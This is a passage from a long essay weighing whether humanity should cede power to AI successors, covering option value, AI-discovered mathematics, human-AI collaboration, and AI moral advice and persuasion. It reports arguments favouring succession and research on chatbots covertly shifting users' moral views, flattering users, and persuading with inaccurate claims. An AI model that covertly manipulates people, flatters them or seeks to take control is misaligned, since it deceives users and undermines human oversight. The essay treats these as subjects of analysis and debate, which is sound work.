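Barnett answered that this arbitrarily privileges the values of the human species. He argued that the present generation will be replaced in any case. It can die of old age over the coming decades and leave the world to younger humans, or it can develop advanced AI, risk being replaced by it, and perhaps live much longer. In his view, delay is therefore not neutral, and it seems to preserve options only to someone who already thinks there is something great about human values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says that antispeciesism,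 the refusal to discriminate by species, is one of the principles he still shares with effective altruists, the group most people in the discussion belonged to.

Barnett's objection about deaths from old age applies to delaying AI, but the commenter mainly proposed aligning it, which would let people live long lives while they thought about succession. The objection is stronger if nobody can align AI without decades of delay.

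The charge of arbitrariness is harder to dismiss, but the formula doesn't refer to any species, and the chances r and f could apply to any group that holds power and might give it up. Humans hold the option because they happen to be in charge now and a transfer of power probably couldn't be reversed. If AIs ruled and could hand power to humans but never get it back, then by the same reasoning they should wait. Barnett is right, however, that the option's value is limited by the judgement of whoever holds it.

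In the same thread, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt stated the condition more exactly: keeping humans in charge preserves option value from your point of view only to the extent that whoever controls the resources will see things somewhat as you do and choose reasonably. Barnett accepted this as a summary of his own view, but the two disagree about how likely humans and AIs are to meet the condition. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge towards views like his and AIs to do so much less, though he didn't argue for this at length. Barnett gave reasons to doubt that humans are especially likely to choose well by the standards of the total view, but these are not evidence that the AIs people actually build would choose better.

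Another commenter tried to show why someone might sensibly favour existing values. In the commenter's example, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. AI aligned with humans gives each of the thousand equal weight, so yours get one part in a thousand. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, and however many sets it draws, the expected weight of yours is one part in a million. Aligned AI is therefore a thousand times better for you, whether your values are utilitarian or anything else.

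Barnett asked whether the same worry applied to the next generation of humans, whose values are also to some extent a fresh draw. He noted that utilitarianism did not really exist in human culture 500 or 1,000 years ago. The commenter agreed that a generation devoted to war and slavery would be a disaster, but expected future humans to resemble present ones more than unaligned AIs would, because they share much more background with us. The toy model makes the extreme assumption that an AI's values owe nothing to ours. Barnett thinks that AIs trained largely on human writing will pick up many human ideas of what is valuable, and if so, the true ratio is well below a thousand. But the advantage would disappear only if AIs resembled us as closely as our descendants do.

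A handover would do the most good where human rule had gone worst, but it is also least likely there, which is a problem for arguments that rely on option value. A cruel regime would not want to step aside for a kinder successor. People who work on preventing extreme future suffering have raised a similar objection to the idea that humanity should survive now and decide later whether its survival was good. So r, the chance of a handover in the cases that call for one, may be much lower than a general faith in human judgement would suggest.

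Someone could accept Barnett's pessimism about humans without welcoming the first AI that manages to take over. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Greenblatt wrote that if he shared Barnett's views about how humans and AIs would use resources, he would want a political campaign for a carefully built successor. Humanity would willingly give this successor most resources, and its moral views would be ones that people could agree were broadly reasonable before knowing their own place in the resulting world. This plan would only work if people could shape an AI's values and stay in control long enough to agree on them.

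## Knowledge: discovery by AI and understanding by humans

To choose a successor carefully, people would have to know what it could do better than humans with aligned AI. An AI that worked for humans could learn from its copies just as Sutton's imagined AI does. So even for knowledge, where a successor's advantage seems easiest to accept, whether succession adds anything depends on which part of knowledge one cares about.

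Discovery, use and understanding are goods that usually occur together. Discovery means that someone or something establishes a truth, for example by proof or experiment. Use means that someone acts on it, as a clinic does when it gives a vaccine. Understanding means that someone grasps why it is true, well enough to explain it and see what else follows.

We can have one of these goods without the other. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours of his first term as a graduate student, in 1985, on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, but Fortnow "had nothing" to offer.

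A humanity with aligned AI can make discoveries and use them, since the AI can supply both proofs and drugs. AI can't give people understanding in the same way, so the dispute is mostly about which minds would understand the discoveries, and whether it matters that some of them are human.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test case because a computer can check a proof completely. The check shows whether a discovery is genuine, so the only remaining question is who understands it.

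The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points by the classical methods. After decades without a real improvement, researchers adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent. They also showed that many other problems were at least as hard, which explained why nobody had found faster algorithms for those either. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, so both hypotheses are false.

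Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm while working on a different task. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The session ran to 16 million output tokens (small pieces of text), with no human input.

Earlier work had shown how to turn both problems into one about a network with two large groups of points and one small group. The task is to count, for certain pairs of points from the large groups, the points in the small group that connect to both. This amounts to computing selected entries in the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), one N by D and the other D by N, where D is much smaller than N. If N²/√D entries are needed, computing them one by one takes about N²√D steps, while computing the whole product and discarding the unneeded entries takes roughly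 N².

Claude's algorithm does better than either. It starts from a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith that splits the multiplication into a tree of smaller ones, and it follows only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. Each wanted entry needs one endpoint that no other entry uses, but it shares the rest with many others. The total is therefore smaller than N² by a factor of D^0.063 in the final version. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

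Anthropic showed them the algorithm in September under a confidentiality agreement. They replaced one step with published results and rewrote the argument so that non-experts could follow it. They also extended the algorithm to answer queries that arrive later, which disproved three more conjectures in some cases. They had generated slightly faster versions with Claude, but left them out because those versions were much more complicated. Afterwards, an Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

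This is a major result, but it has almost no practical use so far. Going by the exponent alone, the new method would save less than 2% of the steps for 3SUM on a billion numbers, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams warn that the constants the exponent leaves out are enormous. Its value is mainly in what people now understand. Researchers had linked problems to show that they were hard, and those same links now extend the speed-up from one problem to many others. The result also raises new questions, such as whether one can find three points on a line, among n points in the plane, in substantially fewer than n² steps.

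Human understanding lagged further behind with Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three of them. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time this takes must grow at least as fast as cⁿ for some fixed c greater than 1. On 16 October an internal Claude model, again with no human input, found an algorithm whose time grows more slowly than cⁿ for every such c, and a proof in Lean confirms it. Anthropic researchers worked with Claude on the presentation, but the site that hosts the paper lists its level of human understanding as "some parts". If this is right, a computer checked a major theorem before people fully understood it.

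The volume of AI-generated papers is a problem too. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model (Fortnow counts 712). If an expert needed a month to absorb each one, the release would occupy about sixty experts for a year. A committee of mathematicians later set up MathHelm (2026) to discuss AI-generated papers.

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal had warned of something like this a month earlier in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major outstanding problems but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI can now produce the solution without anyone going through that process. William Thurston expressed the underlying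 view in 1994 when he wrote that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

Not every mathematician sees the subject this way. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, places his colleagues on a spectrum from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding because they need it to solve problems. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees with the medallists about understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that universities count papers and citations, a practice that rewarded output long before machines became good at producing it.

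### Whether people help or hinder

If humans stay in charge, they will presumably want some part in the work, but it isn't obvious that their involvement would improve it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, each of which tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, 2024).

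The measure was Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One group of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

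These AIs were much weaker than today's, and about 85% of the effects came from tasks in which people chose from fixed options. On open-ended tasks, such as writing, the combination did better by 0.19, though that could be chance. Still, if the pattern holds for stronger models, people will make the results worse on more and more tasks as AI improves, which would count against human rule.

In more than 95% of the systems in the study, the AI offered advice and a human then made the final decision. This may be a poor way to combine them, and pooling their judgements can work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of people and AIs were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes, which cancelled out.

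How long this advantage lasts depends on how much more accurate than humans the AI becomes. Suppose that two doctors are each right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no diagnosis, independently of each other and of an AI, and that the majority decides. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the group is right 80.5% of the time, so adding the doctors improves on the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the group is right about 89% of the time. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 84%, the doctors make the group less accurate than the AI alone. Weighting the votes by accuracy would prevent this at 95%, but only because the two doctors together could then never outvote the AI.

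So human involvement may eventually have drawbacks and no benefits in some jobs. As with Carlsen's chess moves, this is a reason to let AI do the work, but not to let it choose the aims. The 3SUM result came about in much this way. Nobody intervened while Claude was working, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams came in afterwards, when they had something to add.

### Knowledge that no human can follow

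A successionist can accept all of this and still object that humans may not understand what AIs discover. If AIs find the proofs, check them and are the only ones who understand them, the knowledge belongs to the AIs. Humans own it only as someone might own a library in a language they can't read. On this view, keeping humans in charge only holds back discovery, because they are slow to approve things and fund only research on questions they can understand.

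Humans cannot count on keeping the creative part either. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who is taking time away from mathematics to work for Google DeepMind, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. According to Plus Magazine, he thinks it will propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

The bottleneck depends partly on a society's rules for using results. Suppose AIs produce far more results each year than people can understand. A society that insists on understanding each result before using it can use only the few that its people understand. If it accepts computer-checked proofs, it can use all of them, and its people can study whichever ones they find most interesting. A computer can't check a new drug or a new tax in the same way, so somebody has to run trials and wait for the outcomes, but AI successors would have to do that too.

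Questions that no human would think to ask are a harder problem. Human rulers might restrict research to what they could recognise as useful, as in Conitzer's story about the ants. They could avoid some of this loss by setting aside computing power for whatever the AIs find worth studying, much as governments pay for astronomy that ministers can't understand. AI successors might devote far more to such research and so learn more, or they might have no interest in it.

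Understanding often came late even when humans wrote the proofs. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a landmark result in his field. Irit Dinur later found a better one. Fortnow says he only really understood Håstad's result years after that meeting with his adviser, when he and a colleague wrote a new proof. AI could help people understand proofs sooner. He points out that Computational Complexity readers who get stuck in a proof can now ask an AI for help, whereas he would ask the authors only as a last resort. He also thinks Claude writes up proofs better than the OpenAI model behind the October manuscripts.

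It is unclear how much an AI teacher could help people understand. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no significant difference to performance on the task, but the experiments didn't measure what people learned. Making things easy may also hinder understanding. The computer scientist Noam Nisan once told Fortnow that a badly written proof leads to better understanding, because the reader has to work out the details. At about 11, Gowers tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but in the attempt he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. When teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise. An AI that removed every difficulty might leave its pupils knowing more answers but understanding less. Some truths may also have no explanation short enough for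 a human to hold in mind.

Cognitive enhancement could raise that limit if people found safe ways to expand their memory or speed up their thinking, but this is still speculative, and Torres's objection applies here too. A less exotic option is to divide the work among many people. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind whose response appears alongside Doğan's, thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI produces. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, which humans proved in thousands of pages of arguments, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

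Most people already rely on knowledge they don't have themselves. Patients take drugs whose chemistry they can't explain, and experts often do the same outside their own specialities. Fortnow accepts theorems whose proofs he never managed to follow, and Nguyen notes that mathematicians routinely use results they haven't fully understood. If this is no great loss now, relying on an AI probably wouldn't be one for them either.

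The comparison is imperfect, though, because some chemist usually understands the drug, and other people can question and learn from that chemist. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by a group of mathematicians who received over 600 replies when they asked how AI labs should release results, defends this arrangement. According to the paper, mathematicians who publish an argument are by long-standing custom expected to understand it, check it themselves and take responsibility for it, whereas an AI can now produce arguments that the person prompting it can neither understand nor verify. So relying on AI may be nothing new for an individual, but it would be new for humanity to rely on results that no human understands. That could also weaken human control, a separate worry from the loss of knowledge.

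### Why knowledge is worth having

If knowledge matters for what people can do with it, succession has almost none of the advantage that successionists claim. The gain over unaided humanity could be huge, but it would come from the technology, which a humanity with aligned AI would also have. AIs in charge might save the time humans spend approving things, but they would use what they learned for their own aims, which may not include curing people.

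Nguyen suggests another view, that mathematics may be valuable for discovering what is true whether or not we can understand it. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". On this view, what counts is how many important truths anyone establishes. Suppose that successors would establish 100, unaided humanity 1, and AI-empowered humanity 90, because it spends more of its computing power on other things. The successors would then lead unaided humanity by 99 but AI-empowered humanity by only 10. The 90 is only a guess, but it would have to fall to about 50 for the successors to keep even half of their 99-truth lead.

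If understanding matters regardless of who has it, the comparison depends on whether AIs understand anything. If they do, AIs that work for humans understand their proofs as well as they would if they were in charge, so succession would add understanding only if it led to more minds or more curious ones. If understanding requires consciousness and AIs have none, nobody in a world of only AIs would understand the discoveries made there.

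The successionists' claim is strongest if those who run a civilisation should understand the world they run. AI successors would understand it, if AIs can understand at all, while human rulers would fall further and further behind. Good teaching might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it. However, much of this view's appeal seems to come from the thought that rulers who understand more will decide better. Human rulers can delegate decisions about means to AIs, so that thought supports replacing them only if AIs would also know more about which ends are worth pursuing.

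Thurston's view that the point is human understanding is a clearer reason to keep humans alive than to keep them in charge. Succession would end human understanding if it killed everyone, but people who survived under AI rule might have excellent tutors and plenty of time to study. Self-government would still give people some security, because they wouldn't depend on AI rulers' willingness to teach them.

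People at the problem-solving end of Gowers's spectrum may lose out either way. Someone who has spent twenty years trying to solve a problem will find little consolation in a clear explanation of an AI's solution. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians may lose direct experience of mathematical understanding. For someone who values that experience above all, the technology gain is negative, and unaided humanity does better than both of the other futures. The natural remedy is to leave some problems for people to work on without AI, but humans can be sure of that choice only if they are in charge.

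## Moral reflection with AI help

Some successionists expect AIs to become our moral superiors, which would make them better than humans at choosing aims as well as achieving them. Humans could keep the choice of aims for themselves and still ask these AIs for advice. But unlike a vaccine, which protects people who know nothing about immunology, moral advice has no effect until somebody accepts it and acts on it. An AI that was good at persuading people could also persuade them to accept bad advice.

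An AI could be morally superior to humans by knowing better what is right, or by doing it more reliably. An AI adviser could teach humans what is right but could not make them willing to act on it, so a humanity with a perfect moral adviser might still behave badly. An AI successor might also lack this willingness, even if it knew exactly what was right.

### How AI could help people reflect

Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of two people who differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. An AI that forecast the consequences well could narrow their dispute, and it might also come up with arguments that no human has thought of.

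An AI can help people think through a moral question without knowing the answer, by questioning their reasons. It could ask someone who condemns cruelty to dogs but eats bacon what the difference is between a dog and a pig. The person might give up bacon, find a difference, or decide that the principle was too strict. Philosophers call the goal of this process reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles fit their judgements about particular cases.

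AI can also look for common ground between people. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes to pick a winning statement, then revised it after the members criticised it. In all, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were ordinary participants rather than professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

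But a group can agree on something wrong, such as an arrangement that is unfair to outsiders. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens can't strike or organise as the victims of many past wrongs did. Digital minds might not complain either if their makers designed them to enjoy servitude.

Agreeing more does not necessarily make people respect their opponents more. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how they treated political opponents. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes more encouraging experiments, in which people who thought a message came from an AI rather than a person were more open to the opposing side and felt less animosity towards it.

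The most ambitious use would be to predict what people would think after much longer reflection. Earlier research had suggested that language models could reproduce people's answers to psychological questions. But *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that slightly rewording 30 moral scenarios made the models' ratings match human ratings significantly less well. Predicting what someone would believe after a thousand years of study is much harder than predicting their reaction to a reworded question, and nobody could check the prediction.

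### The long reflection and extrapolated volition

Two well-known proposals call for humanity to think before it settles its future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and do nothing irreversible in the meantime. He called this period the long reflection. MacAskill developed the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

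Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should do much of this thinking. The AI would act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would predict how people's wishes would change and act where the predicted wishes agree.

In the long reflection, people reach the conclusions themselves, so they know the reasons for them. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, people, much like Conitzer's ants, might find an AI rearranging the world to suit wishes they have never had. It is debatable whether that would count as succession. Humans would have set the aims if the AI correctly predicted what they would want, but if it was wrong, the AI would have set them and people might never find out.

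AI could also speed up the long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years. This may not resolve Christiano's worry that even a century is too short to choose a successor, because someone still has to decide which simulations to trust, and living people have to accept conclusions they didn't reach themselves.

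Lock-in could end the reflection early. In the past, officials reinterpreted doctrine and rulers died, even in the most rigid regimes. A regime with aligned AI could train AI enforcers to follow one doctrine exactly and copy them forever. Lock-in could happen without a tyrant. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about ideas that spread because they are catchy rather than true and that discourage people from ever reconsidering them. In another of their scenarios, evolutionary forces determine the future and nobody chooses it.

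Preventing lock-in has its own dangers. Some authority would need great power over every company and country to stop them from doing anything irreversible for centuries, and it might not give up that power when the long reflection ended. Handing power to AIs instead would replace the long reflection with whatever reflection the AIs chose to do.

### What people do with moral advice

People already take AI advice on personal matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), whose participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships and later said they had followed its advice. It also cites Landes and colleagues (2026), who varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice and found that few people adopted badly justified advice, which suggests they were not simply deferring to the AI.

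People can also come to like ethical advice from AI. Christian Terwiesch, a Wharton professor, used to love the *New York Times* ethics column but stopped reading it in 2023, after he and two colleagues ran an experiment on AI advice. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), most people wouldn't choose to take ethical advice from a computer, but they feel more positive about it once they see how good it can be. In *A moral Turing test*, people guessed whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a moral choice, and they were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They tended to disagree with judgements they believed came from AI, whoever had written them, but in particularly hard cases they favoured the model's justifications.

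People can like advice without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. People rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, by nearly one standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings). But they said they would give an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

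The AI mostly didn't try to change people's minds, so this isn't good evidence that people ignore good advice. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues had the model make the decision itself, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but it didn't pass that judgement on to the people it advised. When it named a sum to them, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Giving everything isn't obviously right, since a winner might be behind with the rent.

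A developer could train an AI adviser to be less agreeable. The adviser might then tell people more of what it thinks they should do, but it would also try harder to change them.

### When advice becomes steering

AI can be very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

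The AI's advantage came from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had since coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

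AI also changed what people did. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who chatted about something else, those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. So an AI instructed to persuade people rather than advise them can get them to act on moral reasons. But about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The effect on political attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

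Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The main obstacle was that the chatbot had too few opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters, 40% of the people with the biased chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

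Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) likewise concludes that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. That is reassuring about elections, but less so about moral advice, because people who want advice raise the subject themselves. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines how people treat AI as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner. This behavior became more common over time in 68,000 public prompts from 2023 to 2026. Another 140,000 prompts showed a similar trend. They were donated by 52 people, who often hadn't noticed that they were treating AI this way.

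In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then had them discuss some of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change the ratings. The average rating for acts that people had first rated mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average for acts they had rated harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The sample is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation, but a study that randomly assigned the direction of persuasion would be stronger evidence.

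Developers can limit the damage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could move people substantially in either direction. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the AI's effect. These safeguards are harder to apply to ethics, where someone can mislead by choosing which true things to say, and where people disagree about what is accurate.

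Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement through deception. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks relying on AI can be a problem even without deception. In a January 2026 lecture, he described a dilemma between losing agency, the ability to pursue one's ends effectively, and losing autonomy, which requires one's judgements to be one's own. People who refuse AI help will fall behind those who accept it. But the more of their thinking people hand over to AI, including their high-level goals, the closer they come to what he calls "autocomplete for life".

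An AI-empowered humanity has a serious problem if people's aims come from their AI advisers, because humans then set those aims in name only, and succession may have happened without anyone noticing. Koralus suggests philosophical conversation as a model for AI advice, since a good question can change someone's view while leaving it their own. A sophist can ask the same questions, but a philosopher asks them to find the truth. Koralus wonders whether an AI needs considerable autonomy to have that aim. If it does, the best adviser might be one that its users can't fully direct.

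### Whether AI is any good at philosophy

AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence that it will do well at ethics, because a computer can check a proof but not a moral theory. Allen Stairs, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, raised a similar problem when he interviewed his former student Jimmy Licon for *Synthetic Socrates?* (2024). Stairs said that physicists can test an artificial physicist's ideas, but asked what it would mean for an AI to "solve the free will problem". Licon answered that we might judge an AI philosopher as we judge human ones, or value it as a good partner in discussion. The first approach works only while humans can follow the AI's arguments.

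Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, worries that AI will speed up science and technology more than philosophy. In 2024 he compared the problem to hands in AI-generated pictures, which often had too many fingers even when the rest of the picture was good. AI might similarly be bad at philosophy while excelling at other things. Bad moral arguments are harder to spot than extra fingers, and can look fine to nearly everyone. In an earlier essay he pointed out that even aligned AI might accidentally corrupt human values by giving people choices and arguments that their moral instincts can't handle. He added that people could also use AI to corrupt one another's values on purpose.

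Current models seem to lack a philosopher's caution. *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), by Fetzer, describes a study in which Penn State researchers compared how language models and people chose which patient should get the only available kidney. The models often oversimplified the choice and were confident where there was no clear right answer, while people sometimes expressed indecision.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs' ability. He wants AIs to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and he thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably be able to. His main concern is whether they will be disposed to. Philosophers extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and AIs will meet many cases that no human has considered. There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept such as honesty, but people may still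 care a great deal that AIs do it in a human way.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Everyone agrees that brainwashing is wrong, but it is unclear how much emotional rhetoric is acceptable. An AI that could predict its listener's reactions would face this question constantly. It couldn't always ask for guidance, because it might foresee that the answer would depend on how it phrased the question. Carlsmith thinks many other philosophical problems can wait until AIs can help with them, but this one can't, because people need to be able to trust that help. He proposes training AIs on good examples of human reasoning, finding ways to evaluate reasoning beyond the human level, and studying how AIs change when they reflect.

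He doesn't think anyone has to solve ethics before building advanced AI. If AIs follow instructions and humans can correct mistakes, humanity can survive many wrong answers about ethics, as it always has. An AI that ruled permanently would need to be right more often, or at least remain willing to change its mind.

### Where reflection might lead

Even excellent advice might not bring people to the same conclusions. *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays by MacAskill and co-authors that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, is pessimistic about this. One of the essays treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between zero and one. A civilisation that scored 0.7 on each of ten factors would achieve 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3% of what is possible. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* objects that futures can also be worse than nothing, which a product of such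 factors cannot represent. But if the model is even roughly right, people have to get nearly everything right, and modest disagreements could eliminate most of the value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people agree about many things now mainly because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants a future full of pleasure and someone who wants people to get what they want can both support curing malaria. But their goals may diverge as technology advances. With enough technology, the first might aim for minds in undifferentiated bliss and the second for lives full of plans, and each might think the other had wasted the universe.

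Past moral progress isn't much of a guide either, because people today judge it by values that came from the same history. Some moral agreement also came from pressure rather than insight. In 1890, after a long US government campaign against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation and the church gave up the practice.

The pessimism holds whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view may well be so strange that people who learned it wouldn't want to follow it. If there aren't, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two convinced utilitarians could differ over which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1% of what it could be,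 and he now puts it at 5–10%.

Such figures cover any future in which humanity survives, not just those in which humans rule, so they don't prove that humans should step aside, as a successionist might think. A successor would have to hit the same narrow target. If reflection leads people to many different views, it could do the same to AIs. And if people can't agree on the best values, they can't agree on which ones to give a successor.

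### Trade between value systems

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a very good future. Suppose 99% of people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, which needs only the Milky Way, and 1% hold the total view and want as many happy lives as possible. A majority vote could leave the minority with nothing, and dividing the galaxies in proportion to population would give it 1%. But if the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted. The people with the best values could hold as little as a millionth of the power and still have something to bargain with.

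Such trade works only if people want different things. If the majority also wanted as many galaxies as possible, for shrines or for works of art bigger than their rivals', they would have no reason to sell them cheaply. Trade also invites extortion. Someone who knew how much the minority hated suffering could threaten to create miserable minds unless the minority paid. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such threats could cancel or even reverse the gains from trade.

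AIs with varied values could trade with each other too, so trade isn't an advantage unique to humans. But the benefits of trade are a reason against handing everything to one AI or to many copies with the same values. If those values were wrong, no minority with different values would be left to trade for a better outcome. An AI-empowered humanity has that protection only if power stays widely spread and people can enforce their agreements.

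### If people ignore good advice

Successionists can reply that none of this help matters if people won't listen. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that a random president would follow a wise AI's advice, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to share that doubt. Politicians mostly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that after endless reflection they would give the money to strangers, and still buy the present. And an argument that would convince a person after a million years of thought may not convince them in an afternoon, which Moorhouse and MacAskill compare to trying to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

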